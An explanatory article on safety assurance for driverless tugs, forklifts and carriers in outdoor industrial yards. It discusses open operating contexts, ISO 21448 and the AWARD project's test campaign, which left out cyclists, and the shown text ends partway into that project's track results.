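# Assuring the safety of driverless machines in outdoor work yards, where not every condition can be foreseen or tested

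## Work yards, driverless machines and what it means to assure their safety

A work yard is an outdoor industrial area where vehicles and people on foot share space, such as a logistics yard, a port terminal, an airport apron or the grounds of a factory. Vehicles move goods short distances across the yard, often around the clock, and manufacturers now build driverless versions of them. Assuring the safety of such a machine means establishing good reasons to believe, before it starts work and for as long as it runs, that it will not hurt people more often than they and the law can accept. This is hard in a yard because nobody can list in advance everything the machine will encounter. Weather, layout and traffic change, and the machine may meet people its test plans did not include, such as cyclists.

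### The yard and its traffic

Several kinds of machine do the hauling. A yard tug pulls semitrailers between parking bays and loading docks. With a trailer attached, it is about as long as a motorway lorry. A swap-body carrier backs under a container standing on folding legs, lifts it and sets it down at another dock. Baggage tractors pull strings of carts across airport aprons. Forklifts are smaller and carry the load in front. Linde Material Handling's *On the path to autonomous outdoor operation of forklift trucks* (2023) describes four electric forklifts, with capacities of 2 to 3 tonnes, that the German manufacturer automated for a research project.

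The BASF chemical site in Ludwigshafen, Germany, illustrates the traffic around such machines. BASF's *Ludwigshafen site 2023 in figures* reports an area of about 10 square kilometres, with 106 km of road, 230 km of rail track and 38,710 employees. Each day, some 1,900 trucks and 400 rail cars moved there, along with about 30 loads on automated guided vehicles (AGVs), an older industry name for driverless transport machines.

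A fenced site can still contain people from many different firms. Industriepark Höchst, near Frankfurt, is fenced, and about 22,000 permanent staff of some 90 companies work there, according to *Chemical Industry*, a site listing by Germany's trade and investment agency, GTAI. Contractors and visiting drivers add to that number. The Health and Safety Executive's *A guide to workplace transport safety* (2014) advises British employers to treat a site as a shared workplace as soon as another firm's employee comes in to deliver or collect goods. The employers then have to coordinate their precautions and tell each other about the risks.

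Bicycles are a normal part of this traffic. BASF's *Standortordnung* (2026), the rulebook for Ludwigshafen, allows roadworthy bicycles and pedelecs (electrically assisted bicycles) that need no registration. Riders must wear a helmet, and the site management can ban two-wheelers in wintry conditions. According to BASF's *access to the site*, one gate stays open all day to pedestrians and bicycles, while motor vehicles may use it only on weekdays between 5 a.m. and 7:30 p.m. The *Standortordnung* gives trains and AGVs priority, so a cyclist who meets a driverless tank-container carrier must give way, though some may not.

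British guidance also assumes that there will be cyclists on site. The Health and Safety Executive wants them to have a clear view in all directions at crossing points, suggests refuges on wide roads so that they can cross in stages, and recommends speed cushions with a gap for them to ride through. BASF's Antwerp site runs cycling-safety campaigns and courses for its employees, and a speaker in the site's magazine, *ZijAanZij* (2024), admits that the number of bicycle accidents is still too high. That remark covers commutes on public roads as well as the site, so it is weak evidence about the yard alone.

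Figures on bicycle traffic at work sites are harder to find than rules about it. BASF's site figures cover trucks, rail cars and barges but not bicycles. The aircraft maker Boeing once kept 1,300 bicycles for employees at its factory in Everett, according to AOPA's *Northwest Fest*, a page from the American pilots' association. Boeing later replaced them with tricycles because of safety concerns, its representatives told Business Insider. However, Everett is an indoor plant, and the number of bicycles kept there does not show how often a vehicle would meet one. The evidence establishes that a driverless machine on a large site should be designed for encounters with cyclists, but not how many encounters to expect per shift.

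### Between the warehouse and the public road

Driverless transport is well established indoors and now familiar on public roads, but work yards differ from both settings, as the table shows. Most of the table is based on *Safety risk sources of autonomous mobile machines*, by Malm, Tiusanen and colleagues, which draws on risk assessments of port, mining and forest machines carried out at VTT, Finland's technical research centre.

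| Setting | Who can enter | Traffic rules | Speed | Weather at the sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced automated area | Nobody while the machines run; entry stops them | The control system's own | Limited by machine and ground | Affects navigation more than the protection of people |
| Indoor warehouse | Mostly the operator's own staff | House rules | Typically at most 1.2 m/s (4.3 km/h) in restricted areas | Little or none |
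| Work yard | Staff, contractors and visitors who pass the gate | The site operator's, often modelled on road law | Up to 30 km/h at Ludwigshafen | Rain, snow, fog, dust, mud, low sun |
| Public road | Anyone | National road traffic law | Much higher | As in the yard |

Only a fenced area keeps people and machines fully apart, and Malm and colleagues consider total isolation impractical in most places. Someone usually has to go in to switch on a refrigerated container or clear a small fault. Indoors, a vehicle can use an onboard laser scanner to stop before it touches anyone. This works because the vehicle moves slowly and the air is clear.

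Neither condition holds outdoors. Water splashing up from a wet road can blind the scanners near the ground on Linde's forklifts, which makes the protection system stop the truck. The project team built a compressed-air cleaner to blow the drops away. That failure is safe, but Malm and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which the system does not recognise fog and keeps operating without accounting for its reduced detection range.

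Work yards are only partly like public roads. Ludwigshafen applies the German road traffic code by analogy, and the Health and Safety Executive thinks drivers should find site layouts and markings similar to those on public roads. However, different laws apply to the vehicles. Jean-Christophe Blaise of INRS, the French research institute for workplace safety, points out in *Driverless mobile machines*, published by the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation (KAN), that such machines must meet European machinery legislation, which has its own design requirements. The car industry's levels of autonomy therefore do not readily apply to them. Yard machines also depend on external systems, whereas a self-driving car relies on its onboard equipment. A central fleet control system typically assigns the machines' tasks, and access controls determine which machine or person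 may enter an intersection or a work area. Evidence from road vehicles can still be useful in a yard, but someone has to show that these differences do not matter for each piece of evidence.

### From detection to standstill

Suppose a driverless tug is driving down a lane of parked trailers when a cyclist rides out from between two of them. Four things then have to happen in order.

The sensors, usually laser scanners and cameras, sometimes with radar, must detect the cyclist. Software groups the readings into one object and assigns it an object type, which combines a class, such as walker, cyclist or car, with the motion that the designers assume for that class. It then estimates the object's speed and direction by following it across successive readings, a process called object tracking. In the second step, prediction, the software extends that motion a few seconds ahead. In planning,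 it compares the predicted path with the tug's own and selects an evasive manoeuvre: a slowdown, a stop or a swerve. Finally, the brakes receive the command, build up pressure and slow the tug, which weighs several tonnes.

Many machines have a simpler safeguard alongside this chain. A protective zone is an area around the machine in which any detected object, whatever its type, triggers a slowdown or a stop. It needs no prediction. It does need to be long enough, and here a little arithmetic shows why the yard is harder than the warehouse. The distance a machine needs in order to stop is

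d = v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is its speed, t the delay between detection and the moment the brakes bite, and a the deceleration. Take half a second for t and 2 m/s² for a, values chosen only for illustration. At the indoor speed of 1.2 m/s the machine stops in about 1 m. At 30 km/h it needs more than 21 m, because the second term grows with the square of the speed.

Malm and colleagues report that, as of 2019, no detection sensor with a range beyond 4 m was certified to performance level d. These levels grade reliability from a to e, with e the strictest, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks typically requires d for detecting people. With the illustrative values, a machine that has to stop within 4 m must stay below about 11 km/h. Designers who want more speed must combine longer-range sensors of a lower grade or keep people out of the way by other means.

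Braking harder can also be dangerous, because a forklift carries its load on open forks and an emergency stop can throw it off. For this reason, Linde's automated trucks always travel in reverse on their routes, so that braking presses the load against the truck.

The chain can also fail when every part is working. In a demonstration that Linde Material Handling describes, a crash-test dummy suddenly emerged from behind a wall into the path of an automated forklift. Relying on its own sensors, the truck could not stop in time and hit the dummy. A better algorithm inside the truck would not have solved the problem, because the wall blocked its view. When another forklift that could see behind the wall shared its detections over a wireless network, the first truck braked early enough. Because a second forklift might not always be in the right place, the company also mounted eight fixed laser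 scanners at intersections and gateways.

### Hazard, risk and the case for safety

ISO 12100, the general international standard for machinery safety, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. The moving tug and a container that might slip off it are both hazards. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The standard does not prescribe how to combine them. Multiplying them is one option, but Malm and colleagues remark that it is hard to say whether one death equals ten broken arms or a hundred bruises. The probability of harm depends on how often the hazardous event occurs and on whether people or technical measures can then avoid or limit the harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures, including risk from conditions that nobody has identified.

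No machine is safe everywhere, so its designers specify the conditions in which they mean it to work. This specification, called the operational design domain (ODD), covers the machine's routes, maximum speed, weather and surrounding traffic. An ODD might allow a tug to run between two gates at no more than 10 km/h, in daylight and in anything up to moderate rain. Adding "pedestrians and cyclists present" to an ODD is easy, but every test and every choice of sensor must then account for them.

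The next two checks, verification and validation, are easy to confuse. Verification compares the machine with its specification. If the specification requires the tug to stop within 4 m of detecting an adult-sized object, engineers can put a dummy on a test track and measure. Validation checks whether a machine that meets the specification is safe and fit for its real use, for instance whether 4 m is enough for the people who use that lane, and whether the specification accounts for the gap between the trailers. The forklift at the wall shows how a machine can pass verification but fail validation, since flawless brakes would not have protected the dummy.

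The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Test reports alone are not enough, because the argument has to show why those tests, together with the site's rules and the machine's safeguards, support the claim for this yard. The argument should be clear enough for a critic to find any step that does not hold.

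### What the driver used to supply

In a driven vehicle, avoiding harm depended in large part on the driver. Blaise writes that where technical measures could not rule out a collision, the driver was responsible for using the machine safely. That responsibility extended to situations that no designer had described.

Drivers contribute to safety in ways that are easy to overlook. Malm and colleagues mention that a driver can feel an odd vibration, smell something burning or sense that the steering is not right. A driver whose brakes fail may still be able to steer to where the damage will be small, while a driverless machine keeps trying to follow its route. If part of the load falls off, the machine may have no sensor to detect this, and the load stays in the road for the next vehicle to hit. After a collision, there may be nobody there to keep matters from getting worse. Drivers also slow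 down beside a row of trailers because they know people tend to step out there.

Human drivers are an imperfect safeguard, since people take risks on purpose and ignore rules. The Health and Safety Executive put the British toll of workplace transport at about 50 deaths and more than 5,000 injuries a year, including falls from vehicles and overturning as well as collisions. In one of its case studies, an excavator injured a scrapyard worker whom it had struck once before. The driver had no formal excavator training, and the two had been working within 3 or 4 m of each other every day. A driverless machine might well have stopped. But removing the driver also removes an ability that nobody has written down, and engineers can replace only the parts of it that they think of.

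### Deployment in late 2026

Driverless machines already work in yards, though most of the figures come from the companies that make or use them. Venti Technologies automates trucks that move containers within ports, rail yards, factories and warehouses. According to Truck News' *Venti autonomous trucks surpass 500,000 miles in logistics hubs* (2026), the company counts more than 500,000 miles (about 800,000 km) and 340,000 containers, or roughly a mile and a half per container, among human-driven vehicles and without dedicated lanes. If the trucks drove all those miles during the two and a half years of round-the-clock service that Venti also reports, the whole fleet covered about 37 km in an average hour, which suggests a handful of trucks were moving at a time. The totals don't measure safety because they come without a count of injuries, near misses or human interventions. *Venti expands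 driverless logistics operations to major U.S. rail yards* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Venti announced a long-term agreement to bring its vehicles to the terminals of a major North American railroad.

BASF's *Ludwigshafen Site* (2020) described the driverless tank-container vehicles at Ludwigshafen as a pilot project. By 2023 they made about 30 trips a day, roughly one for every sixty trucks, and the 2026 rulebook gives them right of way. Driverless outdoor forklifts are at an earlier stage. Linde showed its first, the E-Matic, to customers and journalists in November 2025. *Linde pioneers with automatic forklift for outdoor areas* (te Lindert, 2025) described a truck that could carry 2.3 tonnes and would at first only move goods between two fixed points. Its scanners could fog up when it moved between areas with very different temperatures. Linde planned months of weather tests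 and expected selected customers to try the truck early in 2026.

Blaise warns that some driverless machines reach the market with a label of conformity before they are fully mature, and that their safety still depends heavily on organisational measures such as keeping the working area clear and training the people in it. Research machines rely on people more openly. In *ADAPT*, Huemer, Murschitz and colleagues (2025) built an off-road forklift for construction sites and found that it performed nearly as well as an operator with more than 20 years' experience, including in light to medium rain. They judged complete reliability unattainable for flexible use on such sites, and designed the forklift so that nearby workers can step in when something goes wrong and then let it continue.

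## Why the list of operating conditions cannot be completed

The designers of a yard tug cannot build and test for every condition it will meet if it works in an open context, which is an operating environment whose relevant conditions nobody can completely list and which keeps changing after the machine's release. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) explain why the list stays incomplete in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*. They work at the German engineering company Bosch and had vehicles in public places in mind, so applying their argument to a fenced yard takes some care.

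A yard is less open than a city street because it has a gate and its own rules, but it is still partly open. Rain falls on it, and at Industriepark Höchst the staff of some 90 companies share the site. According to *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022), a paper on automated cars, dangerous unknowns become harder to reduce as the context becomes more open and complex.

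### From purpose to deductive gap

Poddey and colleagues start with a "validation triangle" of three things that engineers have to get right together: the machine's purpose, the context in which it works, and its realization, meaning the machine as built. A tug's purpose might be to move semitrailers between the gate and the docks without hurting anyone. Its context is the yard, including its people, surfaces and weather. Its realization is a particular set of scanners, software, tyres and brakes.

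Nobody can describe one corner of the triangle without the other two. The facts that matter about the yard depend on the machine's sensors. Poddey and colleagues mention metal structures, which may matter to a machine that senses with radar, and heat radiation, which may be irrelevant until somebody fits a thermal sensor. A yard full of steel containers is therefore a different context for a tug with radar than for a tug with only cameras. The purpose also depends on the context. "Give way" has a different meaning at Ludwigshafen, where driverless transport machines have priority over cyclists, than on a site where people always have priority.

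Nobody can write down the context, the purpose or the realization in full. The context contains infinitely many possible interactions. Poddey and colleagues separate the purpose people have in mind from the one they put into words. A yard manager who sees a particular situation can usually say what the tug should have done, but nobody can present every situation in advance. The written purpose therefore stays abstract, and two engineers can read it differently. "Keep a safe distance from people" might mean half a metre from someone standing still and three metres from someone cycling unsteadily. The realization is hard to describe because a machine's behaviour emerges from how its parts interact. An engineer who understands the brakes, the trailer and the control software separately may still be surprised by what they do together on a wet slope.

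Engineers therefore work with models, which here include written requirements, simulations and the picture in a designer's head. Every step from one model to a more concrete one rests on assumptions, many of them unstated. If an assumption is false, the result may no longer serve the original purpose, even if all the later work is flawless. Poddey and colleagues call this the deductive gap.

Suppose a manager wants a tug that does not hurt people. A requirements engineer writes that the tug shall detect "persons on foot" in its lane and stop for them. The perception team collects images of walkers, the planning team assumes a walking pace, and the brake team calculates the stopping distance from that pace. The finished tug passes verification, but it is unsafe when a cyclist rides into its lane. The mistake was made before anyone had chosen a sensor, when the engineer wrote a requirement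 that left out cyclists.

The test team may well repeat the mistake, because it works from the same requirement. It orders a walking dummy and records a hundred successful stops, which seem to support the claim that the tug is safe around people. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and consider it much more harmful than missing evidence. Later work doesn't repair the omission, because each team builds only on the document it receives. Better cameras and more simulations of persons on foot don't repair it either. Somebody has to go back to the line that left out the cyclist, correct it and redo the work that followed from it. Because the error is in the design, every tug in the fleet has it, whereas a random hardware fault affects one machine at a time.

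The paper also describes a thought experiment in which an all-knowing observer sorts every combination of purpose, context and realization into valid and invalid. Engineers could then check their tug against the boundary between the two, and validation would reduce to verification. Without such an observer, perfect validity cannot be achieved, so Poddey and colleagues aim instead for a system that bears no unreasonable risk, whose developers have stated their assumptions and have evidence for each one.

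The argument that the list cannot be completed is conceptual, and no experiment supports it. It requires both that conditions vary in infinitely many ways and that nobody can tell for certain beforehand which differences will matter to a given machine. The second claim is necessary because some variation is harmless. A yard contains infinitely many shades of paint, for example, and a tug can ignore nearly all of them. The strength of this second claim depends on the machine. A tug that crawls and stops for anything its scanner registers within 4 m relies on fairly few assumptions. A tug that classifies objects and predicts their motion relies on many more, but unlike the slower tug, it can work at a useful speed.

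### How a condition escapes the list

An edge case is a rare condition or combination of conditions that the design or its tests did not cover and that changes how the machine behaves. In the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020), Simon Burton of Bosch distinguished situations that nobody can predict from those whose effect on the vehicle nobody knows about. Designers can also miss a combination of conditions, and the yard can change after the machine is released. These two cases are worth separating from Burton's because the remedies differ.

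Some conditions are missing from the list because nobody thought of them. For example, a worker might put one foot on a hand pallet truck and ride it down a ramp like a scooter. The worker stands upright like a pedestrian but moves like a cyclist, with a loaded pallet in front. A design team that has never spent a night shift in the yard could easily fail to think of this. Asking the people who work there would help.

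A team may also list a condition and then wrongly remove it. For example, it might test the brakes on wet asphalt, find that they hold, and remove puddles from the list as irrelevant. But puddles can also affect the sensors, as they did on Linde's automated forklifts, where splashing water blinded the scanners near the ground. Recording the reason for each deletion helps, because a sensor specialist who reads "brakes hold" can see that nobody considered the sensors.

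Combinations of conditions are harder to list than single conditions. In *Identification and Analysis of Criticality Phenomena within the GIDAS database*, Schoenawa and Neurohr describe a fatal accident on a public road with 16 contributing conditions, including night, rain, dark clothing, tram rails, worn lane markings and a road user who ran a red light. Few of them would be remarkable alone. In a yard, a tug's scanner window might fog over when the tug leaves a heated hall on a cold evening, just as a cyclist in a dark jacket comes out from behind a row of trailers onto wet ground. The designers may have listed and tested each of these conditions separately without considering them together.

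Engineers cannot test every combination of operating conditions. Twenty conditions, each either present or absent, allow 1,048,576 combinations. At ten minutes per test, testing them all would take about twenty years, day and night. Engineers can cut the number drastically, but only by judging which combinations do not matter, and that judgement may be wrong. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, consider complex interactions between the environment and the state of the system difficult, if not impossible, to predict, unlike more obvious conditions such as lighting that affects a camera.

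Finally, a list that is adequate on the day of release may go out of date. If an employer starts leasing electrically assisted bicycles to its staff, riders who used to pass the docks at 15 km/h may start passing at 25. The tug can also change how people behave in the yard. Once workers learn that it always stops, some may step in front of it to save a few seconds. How often a machine meets a given situation also depends partly on its own decisions. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about cars that choose their own routes. If a tug's software chooses the lane past the canteen more often than human drivers did, the tug will meet more cyclists than the drivers' records would suggest.

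### The four areas of ISO 21448

The car industry has a standard for dangers of this kind, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022). It covers vehicles that behave dangerously although no part has failed, because either the specification is incomplete or the vehicle's technical abilities are inadequate. One example in its definitions is an uncommon road sign that the specification omits, so the system cannot process it properly. According to a note, such a gap can be known or unknown at any given point in the system's life.

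The standard classifies scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The yard examples in the table are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a walker uses the marked crossing by day, and the tug stops in time | Area 2: a cyclist comes out from between two trailers faster than the tug can brake |
| Unknown | Area 4: a loose tarpaulin that nobody had listed blows across the lane, and the tug stops harmlessly | Area 3: a worker rides a pallet truck down the ramp before any designer has heard of the habit, and the tug misjudges the speed |

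For area 2, developers evaluate the risk of each scenario and modify the vehicle's functions until that risk is acceptable. They cannot do this for area 3, because they have no scenario to evaluate. Instead, they need enough evidence to be confident that the remaining risk from area 3 scenarios is within acceptable limits, according to the summary of the standard in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024). They can look for new scenarios in real traffic, run a test fleet for a long time, or vary the details of known scenarios, systematically or at random. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) examined ways of reducing test driving on public roads and found none that could fully replace it.

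Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A team could discover two hundred rare scenarios and shrink area 3 considerably, but hardly reduce the danger if the one scenario it missed is a cyclist crossing the lane every morning.

The standard also does not specify when the search has gone far enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, identifies 16 suggested methods for evaluating residual risk but finds no method or metric for the size of the hazardous set. Burton and McDermid find no guidance on how to set a numerical criterion for "few enough" unknown conditions. Putze and colleagues add that the binding requirements are sparse and that developers may assess all the risks qualitatively. They also object that the standard equates the "intended functionality" with the specified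 functionality, although what society demands, what the engineers intend and what they write down can all differ. In the tug example, the manager wanted protection for people and the engineer wrote "persons on foot". The standard covers insufficient specifications, but someone must first notice that this one is insufficient.

The 2022 text is the first edition and was still current in late 2026. ISO has marked it for revision, and a second edition had reached the working-draft stage by July 2026. The standard applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so the maker of an off-road yard machine who follows it is using a standard written for another industry. ISO's *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, a counterpart for diggers, loaders and similar machines, is closer to yard work. It is also intended to apply when someone adapts an existing system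 to a new ODD. But it is still a committee draft, and tugs and forklifts are not earth-moving machinery.

### Are cyclists really unforeseen?

Anyone who reads BASF's site rules will expect cyclists, so it sounds like an excuse to call a cyclist an unknown condition.

The objection is correct about blame. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations holds that automated vehicles must not cause injuries or deaths in accidents that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) builds on this principle and treats any such accident as a sign that the system is not safe enough. The rule applies to road vehicles, but it is hard to see why a tug maker who forgot about cyclists should be excused for not expecting them.

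The tug, however, behaves according to its design, which is based on a particular list of conditions, so common knowledge doesn't help if it never reached that list. The Japanese framework is an example. Its first version, in 2020, covered only controlled-access highways, where nobody expects bicycles. In January 2023 the carmakers extended it to ordinary roads and added scenarios with other vehicles. They added pedestrian scenarios and a framework for bicycle scenarios in March 2026, though they presumably already knew in 2023 that people cycle on ordinary roads.

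So whether a condition is unforeseen depends on the list and the design. Putting "cyclist" on the list is not enough either, because the word covers someone pushing a bicycle, carrying a ladder on one shoulder or riding against the traffic. Any of these may break an assumption the designers made about a cyclist's shape or motion. A reviewer can more usefully check whether the list for this tug includes riders at 25 km/h in this lane, and whether anyone has considered how these scanners register them, than debate whether cyclists are foreseeable in general.

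Road methods also differ in how they handle unforeseen conditions. The Japanese carmakers collect unforeseeable but preventable events as lessons for later improvement, and leave all unforeseeable events out of the safety evaluation. ISO 21448 requires an argument that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. A yard operator who receives a favourable evaluation should find out which approach the evaluators took, because a pass under the Japanese approach does not cover unforeseeable events.

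### Finitely many classes

A more technical objection is that although conditions are infinite in number, they may fall into a finite number of classes, and engineers would need to cover only those classes. In *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues propose to map the infinite open context of road traffic onto a finite, manageable set. They use data and expert knowledge to look for factors associated with dangerous situations, such as a wet road or a pedestrian in dark clothing. They then try to explain how each factor causes danger and describe the results in a catalogue of abstract scenarios. The catalogue has converged when the factors explain everything in the data.

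Some conditions can be grouped by their effect on the tug. A protective zone registers a crate, a dog and a cyclist alike as something inside the zone. Rain varies endlessly, but it affects a laser scanner mainly by changing the distance at which the scanner can detect a person. If every condition affected the tug in only a few such ways, a modest set of tests could cover an infinite variety of weather and objects.

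But somebody has to know that the classes are the right ones. Neurohr (2021), in *Criticality Analysis*, explicitly assumes that the set of relevant factors is limited and manageable, and that the factors leave traces in a growing body of data. Galbas (2020) defends the first assumption by arguing that the factors must be finite in number because humans manage to drive safely, but adds that humans can transfer learned patterns to new situations. This weakens the inference for machines, which may lack that ability. Human drivers might succeed because there are few dangers they need to know, or because they improvise well when they meet an unfamiliar one.

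Tugs also sense the yard differently from humans. The Japanese framework lists disturbances separately for each type of sensor. Reflections off the road surface and nearby structures disturb radar, reflections off raindrops disturb laser scanners, and overexposure and low contrast disturb cameras. A catalogue that is complete for a camera may therefore have gaps for radar, and a tug maker who changes the sensors has to re-examine the classes.

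The assumption about data is weaker for yards than for roads. Road researchers have large accident databases such as GIDAS, the German collection from which Schoenawa and Neurohr took their 16-condition case. For yards, even the number of bicycles is hard to find. More data would not fully solve the problem, because it would still omit any factor that no sensor registers and no accident form includes. Convergence means that the classes explain what people have recorded so far. A later review from the same project, *Advances On The Criticality Analysis For Automated Driving Systems*, discusses key problems that remain unsolved.

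The number of relevant classes may well be finite, even if nobody knows what they all are. Engineers can justify the classes they list better by reasoning from the physics of a particular sensor than by collecting past incidents. A scanner that sweeps a single plane near the ground needs enough light to return from a surface in that plane. It can miss an object because the surface is too dark, too transparent or above the plane, or because the air blocks too much of the light. An engineer can work out that the ladder on the cyclist's shoulder is above the plane without ever having seen a cyclist carry one. But the physics of the scanner does not help engineers predict behaviour, such as whether a cyclist will brake, swerve or carry on when a tug appears.

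### A targeted context of safe operation

In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins of the University of York propose describing only what the safety analysis turns out to need. Without a human to deal with surprises, designers need more confidence that they understand every hazardous scenario beforehand, but describing an open environment completely could be intractable.

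Their description, the context of safe operation, has three connected parts. The first is a domain model, which contains the objects and conditions the machine must interact with safely. The second describes what the machine can do autonomously, and the third describes the scenarios in which it carries out its tasks. They prefer this to an ODD alone because people define ODDs in so many ways. The analyst has to consider the parts together because, in one of their examples, the danger from a failed front scanner on an airport shuttle depends on the junctions and crossings the shuttle has to negotiate.

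Listing every conceivable object with its dimensions, colour and texture would overwhelm analysts with details of no known importance, and designers might build in abilities that the machine does not need. The first draft of the description should mention only broad groups, such as moving and stationary objects. The team then repeatedly makes design decisions, updates the description, analyses the hazards and derives safety requirements, adding detail when the analysis shows a need for it. For instance, "moisture" stays a single entry until the team knows whether the danger comes from slippery ground or an obscured lens.

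For a yard tug, the first draft of the list might include only "people and vehicles, moving". That could be enough for a while if the tug only crawls and stops for everything. Once the designers decide that the tug should predict paths and drive faster, speed matters, and they have to divide people into walkers and cyclists. If they mount scanners near the ground, they also have to add splashing water.

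Osborne and Hawkins tried the method on a robot that delivers small packages in an office building. After choosing its sensors, they added three objects that these sensors had trouble with: a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container. A list based on what people find hard to see would probably not have included the chair. In laboratory tests under different lighting, no single sensor detected all three objects in every condition. In the dark, the robot needed at least its laser scanner and a three-dimensional point cloud.

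The method's only reported application so far is in an office, which has no rain and no visiting lorry drivers. The method also depends on the analysis to reveal where detail is missing, so an analyst who thinks of moisture only as a braking problem will still leave out the splash on the scanners. The loop does require the team to reassess the rest whenever the design or the description changes. In a yard, changes the designers did not make, such as a new gate for cyclists, should also prompt a reassessment, and somebody on the site would have to tell the designers about them.

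## One yard test campaign in detail: what was tested and what was left out

Between 2021 and 2024, engineers on the EU research project AWARD (All Weather Autonomous Real logistics operations and Demonstrations) had to decide which conditions to test four driverless industrial vehicles in. AWARD's *Presentation of the project* (2023) lists 29 partners and a budget of €26 million. The French company EasyMile coordinated the project and supplied the driving software for three of the vehicles.

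*Safety and SOTIF Assessment Report* (Kivikangas, Koskinen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team chose its tests and what happened in them. SOTIF is short for "safety of the intended functionality", the subject of ISO 21448. The lead author worked for CertX, a certification body that was a partner in the project. The public version of the report leaves out or alters confidential details. The vehicles were prototypes, so the results apply to them as they were then and not to later products.

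| Vehicle | Job | Speed in most tests | Test objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EZTow | Pulls baggage carts at an airport | 15 km/h | Car dummy, adult pedestrian dummy, metal and plastic fences, suitcase |
| EZTug | Moves trailers in a port | 20 km/h | Car dummy, adult and child pedestrian dummies, pallet with a plastic box and a traffic cone |
| Kamag | Carries swap bodies between a factory and a logistics centre, partly on a public road | 20 km/h | Car dummy, adult pedestrian dummy, metal and plastic fences, two pallets with a plastic box |
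| Forklift | Loads and unloads pallets outdoors | 10 km/h | Adult and child pedestrian dummies, metal and plastic fences, pallet with a plastic box, traffic cones |

### From millions of combinations to a week on the track

The team began with 28 operational scenarios, such as driving straight ahead, stopping in front of an obstacle, coupling a trailer and approaching a ramp. It then listed conditions for weather (normal, rain, snow, fog or wind), road surface (dry, wet or icy), visibility (day, night or reduced) and data connection (working or failed). Even these coarse categories give 90 combinations, or 2,520 across all 28 scenarios. Kivikangas and colleagues estimated that exhaustive testing would require millions of tests, so they tested only a selection.

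For each vehicle, the team listed what its route might involve, including types of roadway, bends, light, road markings and obstacles. They rated each item 0, 0.5 or 1 for exposure (how likely the vehicle is to meet it) and again for severity (how bad the effect would be). Combining the items gave a matrix of more than 1,000 entries per vehicle. The team removed combinations that could not occur and used the ratings to find the most critical of the rest.

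Rating conditions is a sensible way to decide what to test when time is limited, but it can give a rare danger low priority. In the published example, a wet road gets 1 for both exposure and severity. An icy road gets 1 for severity but only 0.5 for exposure, so it ranks below the wet road whether one adds or multiplies the ratings. It ties with a dry road, which gets 1 for exposure and 0.5 for severity. Ice can't be rated as more severe than a wet road, which already has the highest severity rating. Rating items one at a time also makes it easy to overlook dangerous combinations, such as a fogged scanner window and a cyclist in a dark jacket.

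Practical limits ruled out more conditions. The proving ground at St. Valentin, Austria, has a rain plant about 80 m long that produces up to 100 mm of rain an hour, but the team could not make snow there. All the tests took place above freezing, and the team considered wind irrelevant. Tests with a heavily loaded trailer were too difficult to arrange, so the engineers left them to simulation. The 28 operational scenarios include driving uphill and downhill, but none of the scenarios listed for the track has a slope.

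Each vehicle then had a test week. When time ran short, the team skipped lower-priority scenarios, which were those that other tests seemed to cover or that it expected to be uncommon. For example, it skipped a test in which another vehicle overtakes the Kamag, because the Kamag slows to 5 km/h when something drives beside it and the team expected overtaking at that speed to be uncommon. However, the table of tested scenarios includes this test. The table lists four to eight scenarios for each vehicle, with variations such as the object or the side from which it approaches. Only the EZTow was tested with a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked car, the scenario most like a cyclist riding out from between two trailers.

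The team ran each scenario about 20 times, which is enough to reveal an inconsistent brake or sensor but far too few to find rare failures. People at the track marked each run OK or not OK against criteria the team had set beforehand. For example, a vehicle approaching a parked car had to brake smoothly, stop 2 m away (give or take 1 m) and detect the car without a gap of more than 0.2 seconds.

### The missing cyclist

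The test objects did not include a cyclist dummy, although one success criterion requires the vehicle to slow down and stop completely when a pedestrian or bicycle without priority enters its safety zone. The size of that zone depends on an assumed approach speed of 2 m/s (7.2 km/h), which Kivikangas and colleagues took from ISO 13855, a standard for factory machinery. They explain that the standard's figures apply to walking and are not meant to represent running, though they think 2 m/s also covers a small sprint from a standstill. Most cyclists ride faster than that. A vehicle could therefore meet this criterion in every run with a walking dummy without the tests showing how it responds to a bicycle.

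The omission began before the dummies were chosen. The safety goals from the project's earlier hazard analysis name pedestrians, passenger cars, trucks and forklifts. A cyclist would have to count as an "other road user", and the collision goals that use this phrase concern road users who have stopped in the vehicle's path. This is the same kind of error as in the example of the tug whose written requirement covered only "persons on foot".

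The omission matters more because cyclists may be present at the trial sites. *Impact Assessment and User Survey Results* (Hashimy, Neubauer and colleagues, 2024) mentions occasional cyclists at the port terminal where the EZTug ran its trials, even though access there is strictly restricted. The Kamag's route included a public road with a speed limit of 60 km/h, yet its test objects included neither a cyclist nor a child.

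Kivikangas and colleagues considered which people a vehicle should be ready for. They write that a design aimed at absolute safety would treat every pedestrian as a child, because children are less predictable than adults. Many manufacturers choose not to prepare for the worst case all the time, because the vehicle would become too cautious. They may therefore neglect laws that require drivers to take extra care near children and near intoxicated or disabled people. Few regulations specify safety margins for such vehicles, so the AWARD team had to set its own.

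### What happened on the track

In dry weather, all four vehicles usually stopped for large obstacles straight ahead. They had more trouble with low objects and with people coming from the side. Heavy rain made most of the tests impossible.

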